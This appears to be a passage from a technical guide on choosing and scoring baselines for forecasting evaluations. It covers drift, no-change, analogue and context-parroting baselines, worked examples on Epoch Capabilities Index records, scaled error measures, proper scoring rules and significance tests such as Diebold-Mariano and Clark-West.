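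Campbell and Thompson replied in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008) that an investor would not have trusted a regression whose coefficient had the wrong sign, or one that predicted a negative premium. They ruled out both, for instance by replacing negative forecasts with zero, and many regressions then beat the historical mean. The gains were small, but they argued that even small gains matter to investors. For an investor who weighs average return against variance, using a forecast raises the expected excess return by a proportion of roughly R²/s², where R² is the squared-error skill against the mean and s is the average premium divided by its standard deviation. With a monthly s of 0.1, an R² of only 0.5% raises that return by about half.

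The debate is not fully settled. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov later tested newer predictors on data up to 2021, and most also did poorly, although a few held up.

### Why no change is a weak test of a trend

Exchange rates are hard to predict partly because traders act on predictions. If traders knew the dollar would be 5% higher next month, they would buy it now and raise today's price until most of the expected gain was gone. AI capability has no such mechanism, because nobody can raise this year's benchmark score by buying next year's. Developers who expect progress tend to invest more, which helps the trend continue.

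A forecaster can beat the no-change baseline on a rising capability measure just by predicting some growth. If a series rises by exactly 10 points a year and a learned predictor always forecasts a rise of 8, its skill against no change is 0.8. Yet it underestimates every rise, and the drift forecast would have no error.

Pretrained forecasters tend to underestimate trends. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, generated artificial series with known trends and divided the slope of each forecast by the true slope over the next 24 steps. A ratio of 1 means the forecast continued the trend correctly, and 0 means it was flat. For Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained model, the ratio was 0.80 on linear trends and 0.36 on exponential ones. ETS, a classical method that fits a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern to each series, had ratios of 1.02 and 0.98. On trends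 that levelled off, Chronos-Bolt's ratio was 0.49 and ETS overshot at 1.34, the kind of error damping is meant to reduce.

Cherif also tested six methods on 36 real series, each from eight forecast origins. To measure trend strength, he split each series into trend, season and remainder, then subtracted from one the ratio of the remainder's variance to the variance of the trend plus the remainder. The table shows errors as multiples of the seasonal naive method's error on earlier data, separately for the weaker-trend and stronger-trend halves of the set.

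| Method | Weaker trend | Stronger trend |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2.27 | 2.05 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.13 | 1.74 |
| Theta, which extends a reduced trend | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| ETS | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| Chronos-T5 | 1.05 | 1.46 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.98 | 1.39 |

Drift did worst in both halves. Many of the series have strong seasonal patterns, and a drift forecast that starts from a seasonal peak stays too high. On the stronger-trend series, Chronos-Bolt had a skill of 0.32 against drift but only 0.07 against Theta. On exchange rates, drift had the lowest error of the six methods, but only by a small margin.

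Cherif concludes that the pretrained models gain most on series with weak trends, because they don't extend slopes that don't last. Their lead over ETS on these series is partly due to a few cases where ETS failed badly, so the comparison with Theta or the seasonal naive method is more reliable. The study used only small Chronos models, and other pretrained models may treat trends differently.

### A worked example with the Epoch Capabilities Index

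The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no seasonal pattern and a clear upward trend, so drift is a more natural baseline for it. In this example, the forecast origin is 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out and set a record of 150.0. The target is the record 392 days later, on 3 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Epoch's page on that model gives the record as 167.

The starting values below come from Epoch AI's analysis of the index's frontier, with data as of 1 September 2026. The last column gives the skill of a hypothetical learned predictor that forecast 162, missing by 5 points.

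| Baseline | Forecast | Error | Skill of forecasting 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 11 records from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 137.1 | 29.9 too low | 0.83 |
| No change | 150.0 | 17.0 too low | 0.71 |
| Drift since GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | 160.6 | 6.4 too low | 0.21 |
| Drift since GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (127.6) | 168.1 | 1.1 too high | −3.6 |
| Drift since o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | 165.9 | 1.1 too low | −3.6 |

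The record rose by 23.8 points in the 877 days from March 2023 to the forecast origin. A drift baseline that continues at that rate adds 10.6 points over the next 392 days. From April 2024, the record rose by 22.4 points in 485 days, and continuing at that rate adds 18.1 points over the same 392 days.

The learned predictor looks good against the no-change baseline, slightly useful against the longer drift baseline and poor against either of the shorter ones. Someone who chooses the drift baseline's starting date after seeing the outcome can therefore reach almost any verdict.

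A forecaster in August 2025 would have had trouble justifying April 2024 as the starting date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* identified the change of pace by testing 5,000 possible dates on data up to December 2025, including four months after the forecast origin. The best fit put the change on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which covers nearly every starting date between those of the first two drift forecasts. Epoch's later analysis instead separates the models that reason at length before answering, beginning in September 2024, and finds growth of 14 points a year for them and 6 for the others.

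Epoch's fitted line for the reasoning models gives 165.3 for 3 September 2026, close to Astra's score. It isn't a fair baseline here because 7 of its 13 models came out after the forecast origin. A line fitted to only the 6 earlier models gives 165.4, so the later data hardly changed the forecast. But fitting the reasoning models separately still benefits from hindsight.

Ho and colleagues' extrapolation from late 2025, which they call naive, suffers less from this problem. They published its rate a few months after the origin, but well before Astra. The rate is 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points a year on the index, judging by the scores they give for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Starting from 150, this gives about 164.1, an error of 3 points.

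Revisions to the index have a smaller effect. According to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then re-estimates the other scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so the no-change forecast from GPT-5 is 150 in every edition. Epoch's earlier edition put GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-4 Turbo at 127.25, which changes the drift forecasts to 160.8 and 168.4. Taking GPT-4's score from one edition and GPT-4 Turbo's from another would mix two slightly different scales.

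Uncertainty about GPT-4's true position affects the forecast more. GPT-4's 90% interval in the September edition runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and starting the longer drift at those limits gives forecasts between 158.9 and 163.1.

The target date can reverse the ranking of the baselines. On 1 September, two days before Astra, the highest score in Epoch's data was Claude Fable 5's 162.5. The forecast based on drift since March 2023 was 1.9 points below that record, while the one based on drift since April 2024 was 5.5 points above it. Records move in jumps, so results from a single target date may depend more on release schedules than on the quality of the forecasts.

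Using several forecast origins makes the comparison steadier. The next table shows six-month-ahead forecasts based on the record on 1 January and 1 July of each year, as given in the September 2026 edition. "Average change" is the drift forecast, which uses the average of all half-yearly changes since July 2023, and "latest change" repeats the most recent half-yearly change.

| Origin | Record at origin | Record six months later | Error of no change | Error of average change | Error of latest change |
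|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 126.2 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| July 2024 | 130.0 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 8.9 |
| January 2025 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| July 2025 | 147.5 | 155.1 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | 155.1 | 162.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 7.3 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The drift forecast that uses all the changes has about half the error of the no-change forecast. Repeating the latest change does worse because it follows the jump of late 2024 too closely, and damping that change with φ = 0.8 leaves an average error of about 4.8. The historical mean of the half-yearly records is unsuitable for a series like this and misses by 16.1 on average.

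All three forecasts in the table coincide at the first origin because the record had not moved since GPT-4's release. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The no-change forecast was therefore exactly right for most of 2023, but it has been too low every time the table uses it to forecast six months ahead.

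There are only five forecast origins, and the scores come from an edition that didn't exist at any of them. Still, on these dates, a learned forecast of the record six months ahead would need an average error below 3.8 points, not just below 7.3, before anyone could credit it with doing more than continuing the trend.

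## Building nearest-neighbour baselines

The no-change, drift and historical-mean forecasts use either the latest value of a series or an average over its history. An analogue forecast uses only the part of the past that resembles the present. The evaluator finds the most similar earlier case and predicts that what followed it will happen again. This takes four steps:

1. Choose a description of the present, such as the last two values of the series.
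2. Collect a library of past cases, each with the same kind of description and a record of what came next.
3. Choose a distance, such as the square root of the summed squared differences, and find the library case closest to the present.
4. Copy what followed that case.

Suppose a series runs 2, 5, 9, 5, 2, 5, 9, 5, 2, 5. If the description is only the last value, the library holds four exact matches for 5. The next value was 9 after two of them and 2 after the other two, so the matches give no good basis for choosing between 9 and 2. If the description is the last two values, 2 and then 5, there are two exact matches, and 9 came after both, so the forecast is 9.

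A nearest-neighbour forecast fits no coefficients, so it counts as a baseline, but its result still depends heavily on the choice of description, distance measure and library.

### Lorenz's weather analogues

*The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) describes how weather forecasters worked roughly this way until the First World War, relying on their memory of similar weather patterns. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz formalised the method and used it to study how quickly two similar states of the atmosphere diverge, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles* (Platzer and Chapron, 2025) explains that Lorenz paired each observed weather map with its closest match from another year and tracked how the difference between the two changed over time. Maps from the same week would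 have been useless as matches, since they look alike only because the weather has had little time to change.

Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily maps, covering three pressure levels over the Northern Hemisphere, and found no good matches, so he expected analogue forecasts to fail in practice. Poor matches also led to underestimates of how fast small errors grow, because large differences tend to grow more slowly than small ones.

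Huug van den Dool later calculated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two flow patterns that agree across the hemisphere to within observational error. Climate.gov's *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* repeats this figure and raises the same difficulty for El Niño, which has only about 60 well-observed years.

Matches are much easier to find for a small area, where a few numbers describe the weather. Van den Dool reported in *Monthly Weather Review* that analogue forecasts for a single spot beat persistence, and by a wider margin at the second time step than at the first. When he used several analogues at once, the spread of their forecasts predicted the forecast's accuracy well.

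### Delay embedding

An observer can often measure only one quantity in a system that has several. A photograph of a pendulum in mid-swing shows its position but not its direction, which can be worked out by adding a second photograph from a moment earlier. Delay embedding uses past values in the same way, treating the last D values of a series as the coordinates of a point in D-dimensional space. Two similar stretches of the series therefore become two nearby points.

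A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens justifies matching stretches of past values. Under mild conditions, enough past values of one quantity recover the geometry of the whole system's states, so two stretches that match closely come from similar states, even in variables that nobody measured.

Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting chaotic time series*, used delay coordinates to make short-term forecasts of chaotic data, in which small differences grow quickly. They tested this on a standard equation with a time delay, on convection in a heated fluid and on flow between rotating cylinders. Their method can fit a small linear model to several close neighbours and extend the series with it. Because it estimates coefficients for each forecast, it lies between a baseline and a learned predictor.

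Sugihara and May (1990) introduced simplex projection in *Nonlinear forecasting as a way of distinguishing chaos from measurement error*. The method takes the D + 1 closest points and averages what followed them, giving more weight to closer matches. D + 1 is the smallest number of points that can surround another point in D dimensions, as three points form a triangle around a point in a plane. How accuracy changes with lead time helps to separate chaos from measurement error. Forecasts of a chaotic system start out accurate and get worse as lead time increases, while measurement error on a regular cycle reduces accuracy by about the same amount at every lead time.

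An incomplete description can still be useful. The thesis *Prediction in Projection* (2018) found that forecasts from shortened delay embeddings can match or outperform those from complete ones, with much less computation.

### Why copying works, and how much data it needs

In a deterministic system, identical states have identical futures. If the system also stays within bounds, it keeps returning close to states it has visited before, so a long enough record contains a near-match for almost any current state. A forecast based on that match gradually loses accuracy as the mismatch grows.

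In a chaotic system, an initial mismatch δ grows to about δe^(λT) after time T, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow. The forecast stays within a tolerance Δ for a time of about

(1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If the nearest neighbour starts with a mismatch of 1% and the tolerance is 20%, the forecast stays within tolerance for 3.0 Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is 1/λ and λ is the exponential rate at which small errors grow. Halving the mismatch adds only 0.7 of a Lyapunov time.

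Finding a close match is the harder part. By Kac's lemma, the average time a system takes to return to a region is one divided by the share of time it spends there. Cecconi and colleagues use this to show that the library needed for a match within distance ε grows as (1/ε)^d, where d is the dimension of the attractor, the set of states the system visits in the long run. Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as much data.

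Two versions of a simplified model of the atmosphere, both chaotic, illustrate the point. The version with 21 variables has an attractor of dimension 3.1, and the version with 20 variables has one of dimension 6.6. In the first version, 100 past states were enough to find a match within 1% of the attractor's size, but in the second, 10 million were too few. So the number of variables matters less than how many of them can effectively vary independently, and chaos by itself doesn't prevent copying from working.

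Past records predict tidal water levels well because the level over a few hours has an effective dimension between 3 and 4. This holds even though tides, in fine detail, involve turbulence and a huge number of variables.

### Context parroting

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned the analogue method into a baseline for time-series foundation models. They had noticed that one such model, Chronos, often forecast chaotic series by copying from its context, the stretch of data it receives as input. Their algorithm does only that:

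1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Measure their distance from every earlier run of D values, leaving out the D most recent runs so that the match isn't too close to the forecast origin.
3. Find the closest run and copy everything after it, up to the end of the context.
4. If the forecast needs more values, repeat the copied stretch.

If the context has 512 points and the best match ends at point 400, the forecast repeats points 401 to 512 for as long as necessary.

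The test used 135 chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics, each with three to six variables. Zhang and Gilpin sampled every system at 30 points per Lyapunov time, to make hard and easy systems comparable, and drew 20 random starting points for each. Each forecaster received 512 points of context, about 17 Lyapunov times, and predicted the next 300 points of one variable at a time. The pretrained forecasters were Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai-2.0 and DynaMix, which was pretrained on chaotic systems.

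Parroting had a lower forecast error than all six models. Its forecasts also came closest to the true attractor by KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The table gives results for parroting and four of the models. Errors are in standard deviations of the series, and the skill column uses parroting as the baseline.

| Forecaster | Lyapunov times before the forecast fails | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time | Skill against parroting | KL divergence from the true attractor |
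|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parroting | 2.15 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 | −0.27 | 0.173 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 1.07 | 0.440 | −0.89 | 0.345 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 | −0.62 | 0.354 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 | −1.11 | 0.346 |

On average, Chronos, which often copies, comes closest to matching parroting's accuracy. Several other models' forecasts flatten towards the mean and miss the oscillations. Parroting used about a millionth of the computation Chronos did. Its error varies widely, with a standard deviation almost as large as the mean.

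The main comparison uses a percentage error that favours parroting. It divides each miss by the combined size of the forecast and the outcome. Zhang and Gilpin rescaled every series to have a mean of zero, and a forecast of exactly zero gets the worst possible score, 200, whatever the outcome, so the measure penalises models that fall back on the mean. This can't explain the whole result, because parroting also comes first on absolute and squared error.

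At lead times where nothing is predictable, however, a copied stretch is in effect a random draw from the series. Its expected squared error is twice that of the historical mean, for the same reason that a no-change forecast does badly on independent draws. A long-range test should therefore include the historical mean as well.

#### Context length and dimension

As the context grows, the distance to the nearest match shrinks as L^(−1/d), where L is the number of points in the context and d is the dimension of the attractor. This rate comes from rearranging Cecconi and colleagues' result for how many points are needed to find a match within a given distance. The one-step forecast error shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes four times the context when d = 2 and 64 times when d = 6.

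Zhang and Gilpin estimated the exponent for each chaotic system and found that it had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with 1/d. Other researchers had found that language models' forecasts of dynamical systems improve with context length by a similar power law, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that copying may partly explain this. Language models develop circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. Combining several such circuits could produce parroting. So an error that falls with context length according to this law doesn't by itself show that a pretrained model has learned anything about the system.

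#### Limits and later work

Chronos beats parroting on short contexts, perhaps because it can continue a local trend when there is little to copy. Parroting also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Zhang and Gilpin leave to future work a version for series that drift or grow. They present parroting as a test for foundation models, not as a replacement for them.

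Other models already beat parroting on some tasks. Zhang and Gilpin also tested the models on turbulence, electrocardiograms, electronic circuits and coupled oscillators, with three measures for each. Parroting was best or tied for best in 7 of the 12 comparisons and always in the top three. Moirai had lower absolute error than parroting on turbulence, for example, and TimesFM came closer to the circuits' attractor. In forecasts longer than 300 Lyapunov times, DynaMix was better at ranking the chaotic systems by how fast errors grow in them. The study tested neither TimesFM-3 nor Chronos-2, so its rankings may not apply to those newer models.

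Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, tested a simpler copying rule that repeats the last complete period of a series. They compared it with six kinds of neural network trained on seven standard data sets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. When the networks saw only the last 12 points, the rule's squared error was 8% to 44% lower than theirs on four data sets and 4% to 25% higher on the other three. Two of those three had weak periodic patterns or a dominant trend, and in the third the period differed between variables.

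The rule won partly because it had access to more past data than the networks, covering a whole day or week. On one data set with values every 15 minutes, the rule's squared error for forecasts one day ahead was 0.427, and the networks' average was 0.834. When the networks received a full day of data, their error fell to 0.332, which raised their squared-error skill against the rule from −0.95 to 0.22.

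Cakiroglu and colleagues also warn about a common formula for this rule, which copies the value one period before the target date. If the lead time is longer than a period, that value comes after the forecast origin, so the baseline uses data from the future. Parroting avoids this by repeating the copied stretch.

### Series that keep rising

Parroting relies on a series returning to earlier values, which a record score on an AI benchmark never does. In the series 10, 12, 15, 19, 24, 30, parroting with D = 1 finds that 24 is the past value closest to 30 and copies the 30 that followed it. There are no later values to copy, so it predicts 30 at every lead time, the same as the no-change forecast.

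Longer descriptions make this worse. With D = 2, the algorithm has to leave out the most recent runs, so its best match for 24 and 30 is 15 and 19, and it forecasts the next value after those, 24. With D = 3, it forecasts 19. If the series is a record, both forecasts must be wrong because a record can't fall below its latest value, 30. Any learned predictor that forecasts at least 30 would look good by comparison.

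Matching on changes is more sensible. The increments are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The earlier increment closest to the latest one, 6, is 5. It was followed by an increment of 6, so the forecast is 30 + 6 = 36. Matching on percentage changes gives yet another forecast. The latest rise, from 24 to 30, is 25%, the same as the rise from 12 to 15. That earlier rise was followed by one of 26.7%, from 15 to 19, so the forecast is 38.

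| What the evaluator matches | Closest past case | What followed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Increment | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Percentage growth | 25% | 26.7% | 38 |

The forecast of 36 is the same as repeating the latest increment. The increments also rise without recurring, so the nearest match to the latest increment is the one just before it, which was followed by the latest increment itself. If the increments go on growing by 1, the next value is 37. Averaging what followed all four earlier increments gives 34.5, close to the drift forecast of 34, so using more neighbours moves this forecast away from the latest change and towards the average trend.

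In real data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, matching on half-yearly changes becomes possible from July 2024, when one earlier change has a known successor. At three of the four forecast origins from then on, the analogue forecast is again identical to the forecast from repeating the latest change.

| Origin | Latest change | Closest earlier change | Change that followed it | Actual next change |
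|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| January 2025 | 12.7 | 3.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| July 2025 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 12.7 | 7.6 |
| January 2026 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

The analogue forecast misses by 5.5 points on average. Over the same four forecast origins, the average miss is 8.1 points for assuming no change, 4.9 for repeating the latest change and 3.8 for drift. Four cases are too few to show which rule is better in general, but they give no reason to prefer a nearest-neighbour baseline to drift for a single capability series.

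### Borrowing cases from other series

An analogue forecast is more useful when the library includes other benchmarks, models or training runs. When scores on a benchmark first reach 40%, its own history contains no earlier match, but a forecaster can look at how scores on older benchmarks changed after reaching that level. Similarly, a forecaster can match an unfinished training run with the beginnings of finished ones, and a router can choose a model for a question by looking up similar questions.

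Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rose from 25% to 40% over the past year, and the library contains three older benchmarks.

| Older benchmark | Score a year before the match | Score at the match | Score a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 42% | 71% |
| B | 35% | 41% | 48% |
| C | 60% | 78% | 88% |

If the comparison uses level alone, B is closest to the new benchmark's 40%, and adding B's later rise of 7 points gives a forecast of 47%. If the comparison also uses the previous year's change, the new benchmark is at (40, 15), A at (42, 22) and B at (41, 6). A is now closest, at a distance of 7.3 compared with 9.1 for B, and adding A's later rise of 29 points gives a forecast of 69%. If the outcome were 60%, a learned predictor that forecast 55% would have a skill of 0.62 against the level-only baseline and 0.44 against the baseline that uses both level and change.

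An evaluator should copy the change in score rather than the final score, because the new benchmark starts from a slightly different level. For a benchmark near the ceiling, whose closest case is C, it is better to copy the change in log-odds.

#### Small and related libraries

If n cases are spread evenly over d independent features, the closest case is roughly n^(−1/d) of each feature's range away. For 50 cases, that is 2% with one feature, 14% with two and 52% with six. Searching 50 models for a match on parameter count, training compute, release date and several test scores at once can therefore easily produce a nearest neighbour that isn't similar at all. Scores on related tests are correlated, which lowers the effective number of features, but one or two well-chosen features are still safer than a long list.

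Library cases are also related to each other. A strong new model can raise the record on ten benchmarks in the same month, and those ten rises mostly reflect one event. If n cases have errors of equal size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For 20 cases with ρ = 0.5, that is 1.9. The split rules for test data apply to the library as well, and every library case needs an outcome that was known at the forecast origin. In the example, A is a valid case only if its year of follow-up had already ended.

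Even a perfect match can have a different future, because the description always leaves something out. Platzer and Chapron simulated a system with random small-scale disturbances that the description didn't include. These disturbances caused most of the spread among the outcomes of 50 analogues, except at very short lead times, where imperfect matches mattered more. Two benchmarks with the same scores and the same recent growth may diverge because developers start training for only one of them. Averaging the outcomes of several neighbours reduces this kind of error, unless the neighbours are all products of the same event.

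#### Choosing the distance

Features in different units need rescaling before their differences are added up. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the library is a reasonable default, but it treats every feature as equally important. Viswanath, Liang and Serkh (2013) show that this can be wasteful, because a good match in a deterministic system has to be very close in the directions in which errors grow but can be much further away in the directions in which they shrink. In the three-benchmark example, a small difference in last year's growth might matter much more for the forecast than the same difference in level.

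An evaluator can estimate such weights without the test data by hiding one library case together with everything related to it, forecasting that case from the rest, and repeating this for every group. The evaluator then uses the features, weights and number of neighbours that gave the lowest average error, unchanged, in the test. With only a handful of independent groups, this search will mostly fit noise, so it is better to fix one simple distance in advance and report the results for one, three and five neighbours, without picking the best afterwards.

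The written plan also needs a rule for cases with no good match. The evaluator can set a maximum distance, again using only the library, and use the drift forecast whenever the nearest case is farther away than that. The evaluator should report the share of forecasts that fall back on drift beside the skill score. If that share is 80%, the comparison is mostly a second test against drift.

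## Scoring the comparison and testing whether the gain is real

The learned predictor and the baseline each produce a set of errors on the same cases. The evaluator has to reduce the two sets to a single figure and judge whether luck could have produced it.

### Scaled errors

Many papers don't report a skill score under that name. They use other measures that divide a forecast's error by a baseline's error, and the divisors differ.

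Theil's U, in its most common form, is the forecast's root mean squared error divided by that of the no-change forecast on the same cases. A value below 1 means the forecast had a smaller error than the no-change forecast. An older measure with the same name always lies between 0 and 1 and involves no baseline, so anyone reporting U should state which one they used.

The out-of-sample R² is the skill score for squared errors:

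R² = 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σ(y − b)²,

where y is the outcome, f the forecast and b the baseline forecast. If b is the no-change forecast, R² equals 1 − U². Studies of share returns differ in their choice of b. Goyal and Welch used the historical mean, whereas Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, use a return of zero, because the average past return of a single share is a noisy estimate.

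The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecast's average absolute error by the average one-step error of the no-change forecast on the data before the origin. Cherif used a seasonal version, which replaces the no-change forecast with the seasonal naive forecast. Because the divisor comes from earlier data, the baseline itself may not score 1, and a forecast that scores above 1 can still beat it. On Cherif's stronger-trend series, the seasonal naive method scored 1.74 and Chronos-Bolt scored 1.39, a fifth less error.

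The half-yearly drift forecasts of the Epoch Capabilities Index give a different figure on each measure.

| Measure | Divisor | Value for the drift forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in absolute error | No-change error on the same five cases | 0.47 |
| Theil's U | No-change root mean squared error on the same cases | 0.67 |
| Out-of-sample R² | No-change squared error on the same cases | 0.55 |
| MASE, January 2026 origin only | Average half-yearly change before the origin | 0.28 |

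The no-change forecast has a MASE of 1.28 at the January 2026 origin because the next change was larger than the average earlier change. MASE is undefined at the January 2024 origin because the record hadn't changed in the previous half-year, which makes the divisor zero.

### Averaging over many series

Suppose a predictor has half the baseline's error on one series and twice the baseline's error on another. Dividing the predictor's error by the baseline's gives ratios of 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the predictor look 25% worse. Dividing the baseline's error by the predictor's gives 2 and 0.5, which have the same mean, so the baseline looks 25% worse.

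The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It averages the logarithms and converts back, which gives √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in either direction. *TS-ICL* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecaster, takes the geometric mean of its scores over 98 tasks for this kind of comparison. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, uses ordinary averages of ratios but confirms that the same single model beats the baseline at every lead time under the geometric mean.

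A geometric mean reduces the influence of a tiny baseline error but doesn't remove it. For example, if a comparison uses ten series in the same units, the baseline might miss by 1 and the predictor by 0.8 on nine of them. On the tenth, which barely moves, the baseline might miss by 0.001 and the predictor by 0.1. The ratio of the predictor's error to the baseline's is then 0.8 on each of the nine series and 100 on the tenth, so the ordinary average of the ratios is 10.7 and the geometric mean is 1.30. Both make the predictor look worse than the baseline, although it did better on nine series and missed by very little on the tenth.

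Summing the errors before dividing gives 7.3/9.001, or 0.81. This pooled ratio works only when the errors share a unit, and series with large errors dominate it. In Brini's data, one of the 50 assets, a futures contract, accounts for 15.7% of one model's pooled loss at the weekly lead time. If the units differ, the evaluator can exclude nearly flat series or set a minimum for the divisor, provided the rule is in the written plan and the report gives how many series it affects.

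### Scoring probabilities

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a model will pass a test. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Squared error, also called the Brier score, is proper. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when q = p. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25 and stating 1 gives 0.30.

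Absolute error isn't a proper score because it rewards false certainty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. The logarithmic score, which is the negative natural log of the probability given to what happened, is proper but heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If an event happens, a forecast of 50% scores 0.69, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6, and a forecast of zero scores infinity.

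For a numerical target such as a benchmark score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared errors of the forecast's implied probabilities at every possible threshold. For a single-number forecast, it reduces to the absolute error. Using CRPS to compare a full distribution with a single-number no-change forecast is unfair to the baseline. If outcomes are normally distributed around the last value, giving the no-change forecast the correct spread lowers its expected CRPS by 29%, even though the spread adds no information about whether the value will rise or fall. The baseline therefore needs a spread too, which the evaluator can estimate from the no-change forecast's past errors.

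### How much of the predictable part a forecast captures

Random variation usually makes a skill score of 1 unreachable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, measure a forecast against the best error that its inputs allow:

completeness = (E_naive − E_forecast) / (E_naive − E_best).

Completeness is the skill score divided by the highest skill score possible with the same inputs, so a naive rule has a completeness of 0% and the best possible use of the inputs has 100%.

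Their first example uses 8,906 valuations from 179 students in Zurich. Each student stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries, and the task is to predict that payment from the two prizes and their probabilities. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table that predicts the average answer for each lottery in the training data. Each lottery has about 178 answers, so these averages are fairly reliable.

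| Forecast | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory, which allows for people giving too much or too little weight to probabilities, has a skill of 0.35 against the naive rule. That is about 95% of the 0.37 that any formula could achieve with the same inputs, so a better formula would gain very little. A large improvement would need new inputs, such as how the same student valued other lotteries. The standard errors are between 3 and 4.5, so the 95% is not precise.

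Completeness can also correct a misleading comparison between data sets. A model of how people play unfamiliar games lowered the rate of wrong predictions from 0.66 to 0.49 on one set of games and to 0.44 on another. Its completeness was nearly the same on both sets, 68% and 67%, because the best achievable rate was also lower on the second set, at 0.34 compared with 0.41.

The method needs many outcomes for identical inputs, such as repeated attempts by the same model at the same question. A history of record benchmark scores has only one outcome per date, so a lookup table cannot show how much of it was predictable.

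### Testing whether a difference is more than luck

The Diebold-Mariano test is the usual way to compare two forecasts. It uses the difference in loss for each case, d = (baseline's loss) − (forecast's loss), and its statistic is the average of d divided by the standard error of that average. When forecasts h steps ahead overlap, their loss differences are correlated, so the standard error accounts for correlations between differences up to h − 1 steps apart.

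With few cases the statistic is too optimistic, and Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying it by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and comparing the result with a t-distribution. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, have about 200 days of forecasts reaching up to 20 days ahead, and the correction lowers their statistics by a tenth.

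For example, across the five half-yearly forecasts of the Epoch index, the drift forecast's error is smaller than the no-change error by 0, 1.9, 4.1, 5.4 and 5.8 points, an average of 3.4. The corrected statistic is 3.1, above the threshold of 2.8 for five cases, so drift is better than no change at the usual 5% level. Against the forecast that repeats the latest change, drift's average advantage is 0.9 points and the statistic is 0.5, so the difference is not significant. Even the first result assumes that the differences are independent and roughly normal, and five numbers are too few to check that.

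#### Models that contain the baseline

Some models become the baseline when one of their coefficients is zero. For example, the drift forecast becomes the no-change forecast when the estimated drift is zero. If the true drift is zero, estimation error makes the drift forecast less accurate on average than the no-change forecast, and this counts against the larger model in the Diebold–Mariano test.

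Clark and West's test adds the squared gap between the two forecasts back to each difference:

(y − b)² − (y − f)² + (f − b)².

This expression simplifies to 2(y − b)(f − b), which is positive whenever the forecast departs from the baseline in the right direction. The predictor that got every direction right but overshot would therefore pass the test despite having more error than the baseline. Passing is evidence that the extra variables have some predictive content, but it doesn't make the forecast ready to use. The correction isn't justified for a pretrained network used without any fitting, because such a network isn't an enlarged version of the no-change rule.

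An encompassing regression estimates how much weight the forecast deserves:

y − b = λ(f − b) + error.

If λ is 0, the baseline already contains all the useful information in the forecast. If λ is 1, the baseline adds nothing to the forecast, and if λ is in between, a mixture of the two does best. Subtracting b from both sides is essential when the series has a trend, because a regression of levels on levels would fit almost perfectly for any forecast near the last value. To test for incremental skill, the evaluator uses as b the simple method with the same inputs as the learned forecast.

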